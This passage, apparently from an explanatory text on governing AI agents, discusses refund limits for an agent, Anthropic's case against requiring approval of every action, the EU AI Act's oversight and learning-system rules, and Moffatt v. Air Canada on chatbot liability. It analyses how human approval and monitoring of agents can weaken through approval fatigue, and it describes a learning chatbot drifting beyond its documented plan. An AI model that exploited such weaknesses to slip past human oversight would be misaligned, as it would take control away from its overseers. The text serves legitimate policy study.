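A shop could use all three together by setting a firm ceiling based on what it can afford to lose, giving version C more freedom below that ceiling as its record improves, and asking the vendor for outside evidence that the approval step works as advertised. It should not let a good record raise the ceiling automatically, because the worst possible loss stays the same however many small refunds have gone well.

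### Should the law require approval of every action?

After studying how people use Claude Code, Anthropic concluded that requiring a particular pattern of interaction, such as human approval of every action, would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary. Part of its evidence is that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often.

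The evidence on approval fatigue supports the first half of this argument. If a law made the clerk click 400 times a day, she would probably check each action less carefully. The second half is harder to establish, because a person who is able to intervene may not do so, and an inspector can verify that someone approved an action much more easily than that someone was ready to stop it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells agents that would be less attractive if users had to approve everything. The argument is weakest for actions that are rare, serious and irreversible. A clerk who has to approve two such actions a week has little reason to tire of them, and by the time she could interrupt one, it would be too late.

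### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's legislators took an approach closer to Anthropic's than one might expect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

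- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action. The Act comes close to that only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match from such a system before anybody acts on it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk would presumably lack that authority if her manager reinstated every refund she rejected.

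Two other provisions cover systems that keep learning. Under Article 15(4), developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment chatbot might interview applicants and learn from whom the company hires. If it favours people who write fluent English, the company will hire more of them, and the next round of training will seem to confirm that fluency predicts success. The developer has to look for such loops and counteract them.

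Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally calls for a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. But changes made through learning don't count as substantial if the developer determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The developer of the recruitment chatbot might document a plan to retrain it every month on approved interviews and keep its error rates within stated limits. If the chatbot later started to judge applicants' personalities from their voices, it would go beyond that plan and need a new assessment. Developers of recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves, whereas Feng and colleagues' certificates require an outside tester.

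All these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most customer-service chatbots aren't among them. The classification depends on purpose, so a chatbot that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits is normally high-risk, even if it runs on a simple model. An assistant that pays refunds to thousands of customers without supervision normally isn't, nor is a chatbot that only explains how to apply for a loan. Whatever a chatbot's purpose, Article 50 requires its developer to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious.

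The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

### Who answers for what a chatbot says?

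A company can be liable for what its chatbot says, even without a special law on AI. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought tickets and then applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

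Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

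Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, and the case concerned a false statement, not a payment or other action. Still, the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on how independent the chatbot was. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal described chatbots in general as automated systems. Moffatt's conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, so the reply may well have come from a script that someone at the airline had written.

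Involving a person after the mistake didn't settle the matter either. An Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used misleading words, but the airline still refused the refund and offered him a C$200 coupon. The employee couldn't or wouldn't correct the error, so Moffatt had to contest it at a tribunal.

Air Canada's staff could hardly have approved every chatbot answer before customers saw it. If each review had cost C$1.50 and reviewers had caught 60% of errors, reviewing would have saved money only if more than about 1 answer in 260 would otherwise have led to a loss of about C$650. Testing the chatbot's answers against the published policy would have been much cheaper, because one correction would have protected every later customer who asked the same question.

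The decision also limits the effect of Zheng and colleagues' proposal that a company choose how much accountability to accept. Air Canada tried to accept none for its chatbot, and the tribunal held it responsible anyway. If version B promises a customer free return postage, the shop may therefore have to pay for it, even though version B has no tools and no permission to spend the shop's money.
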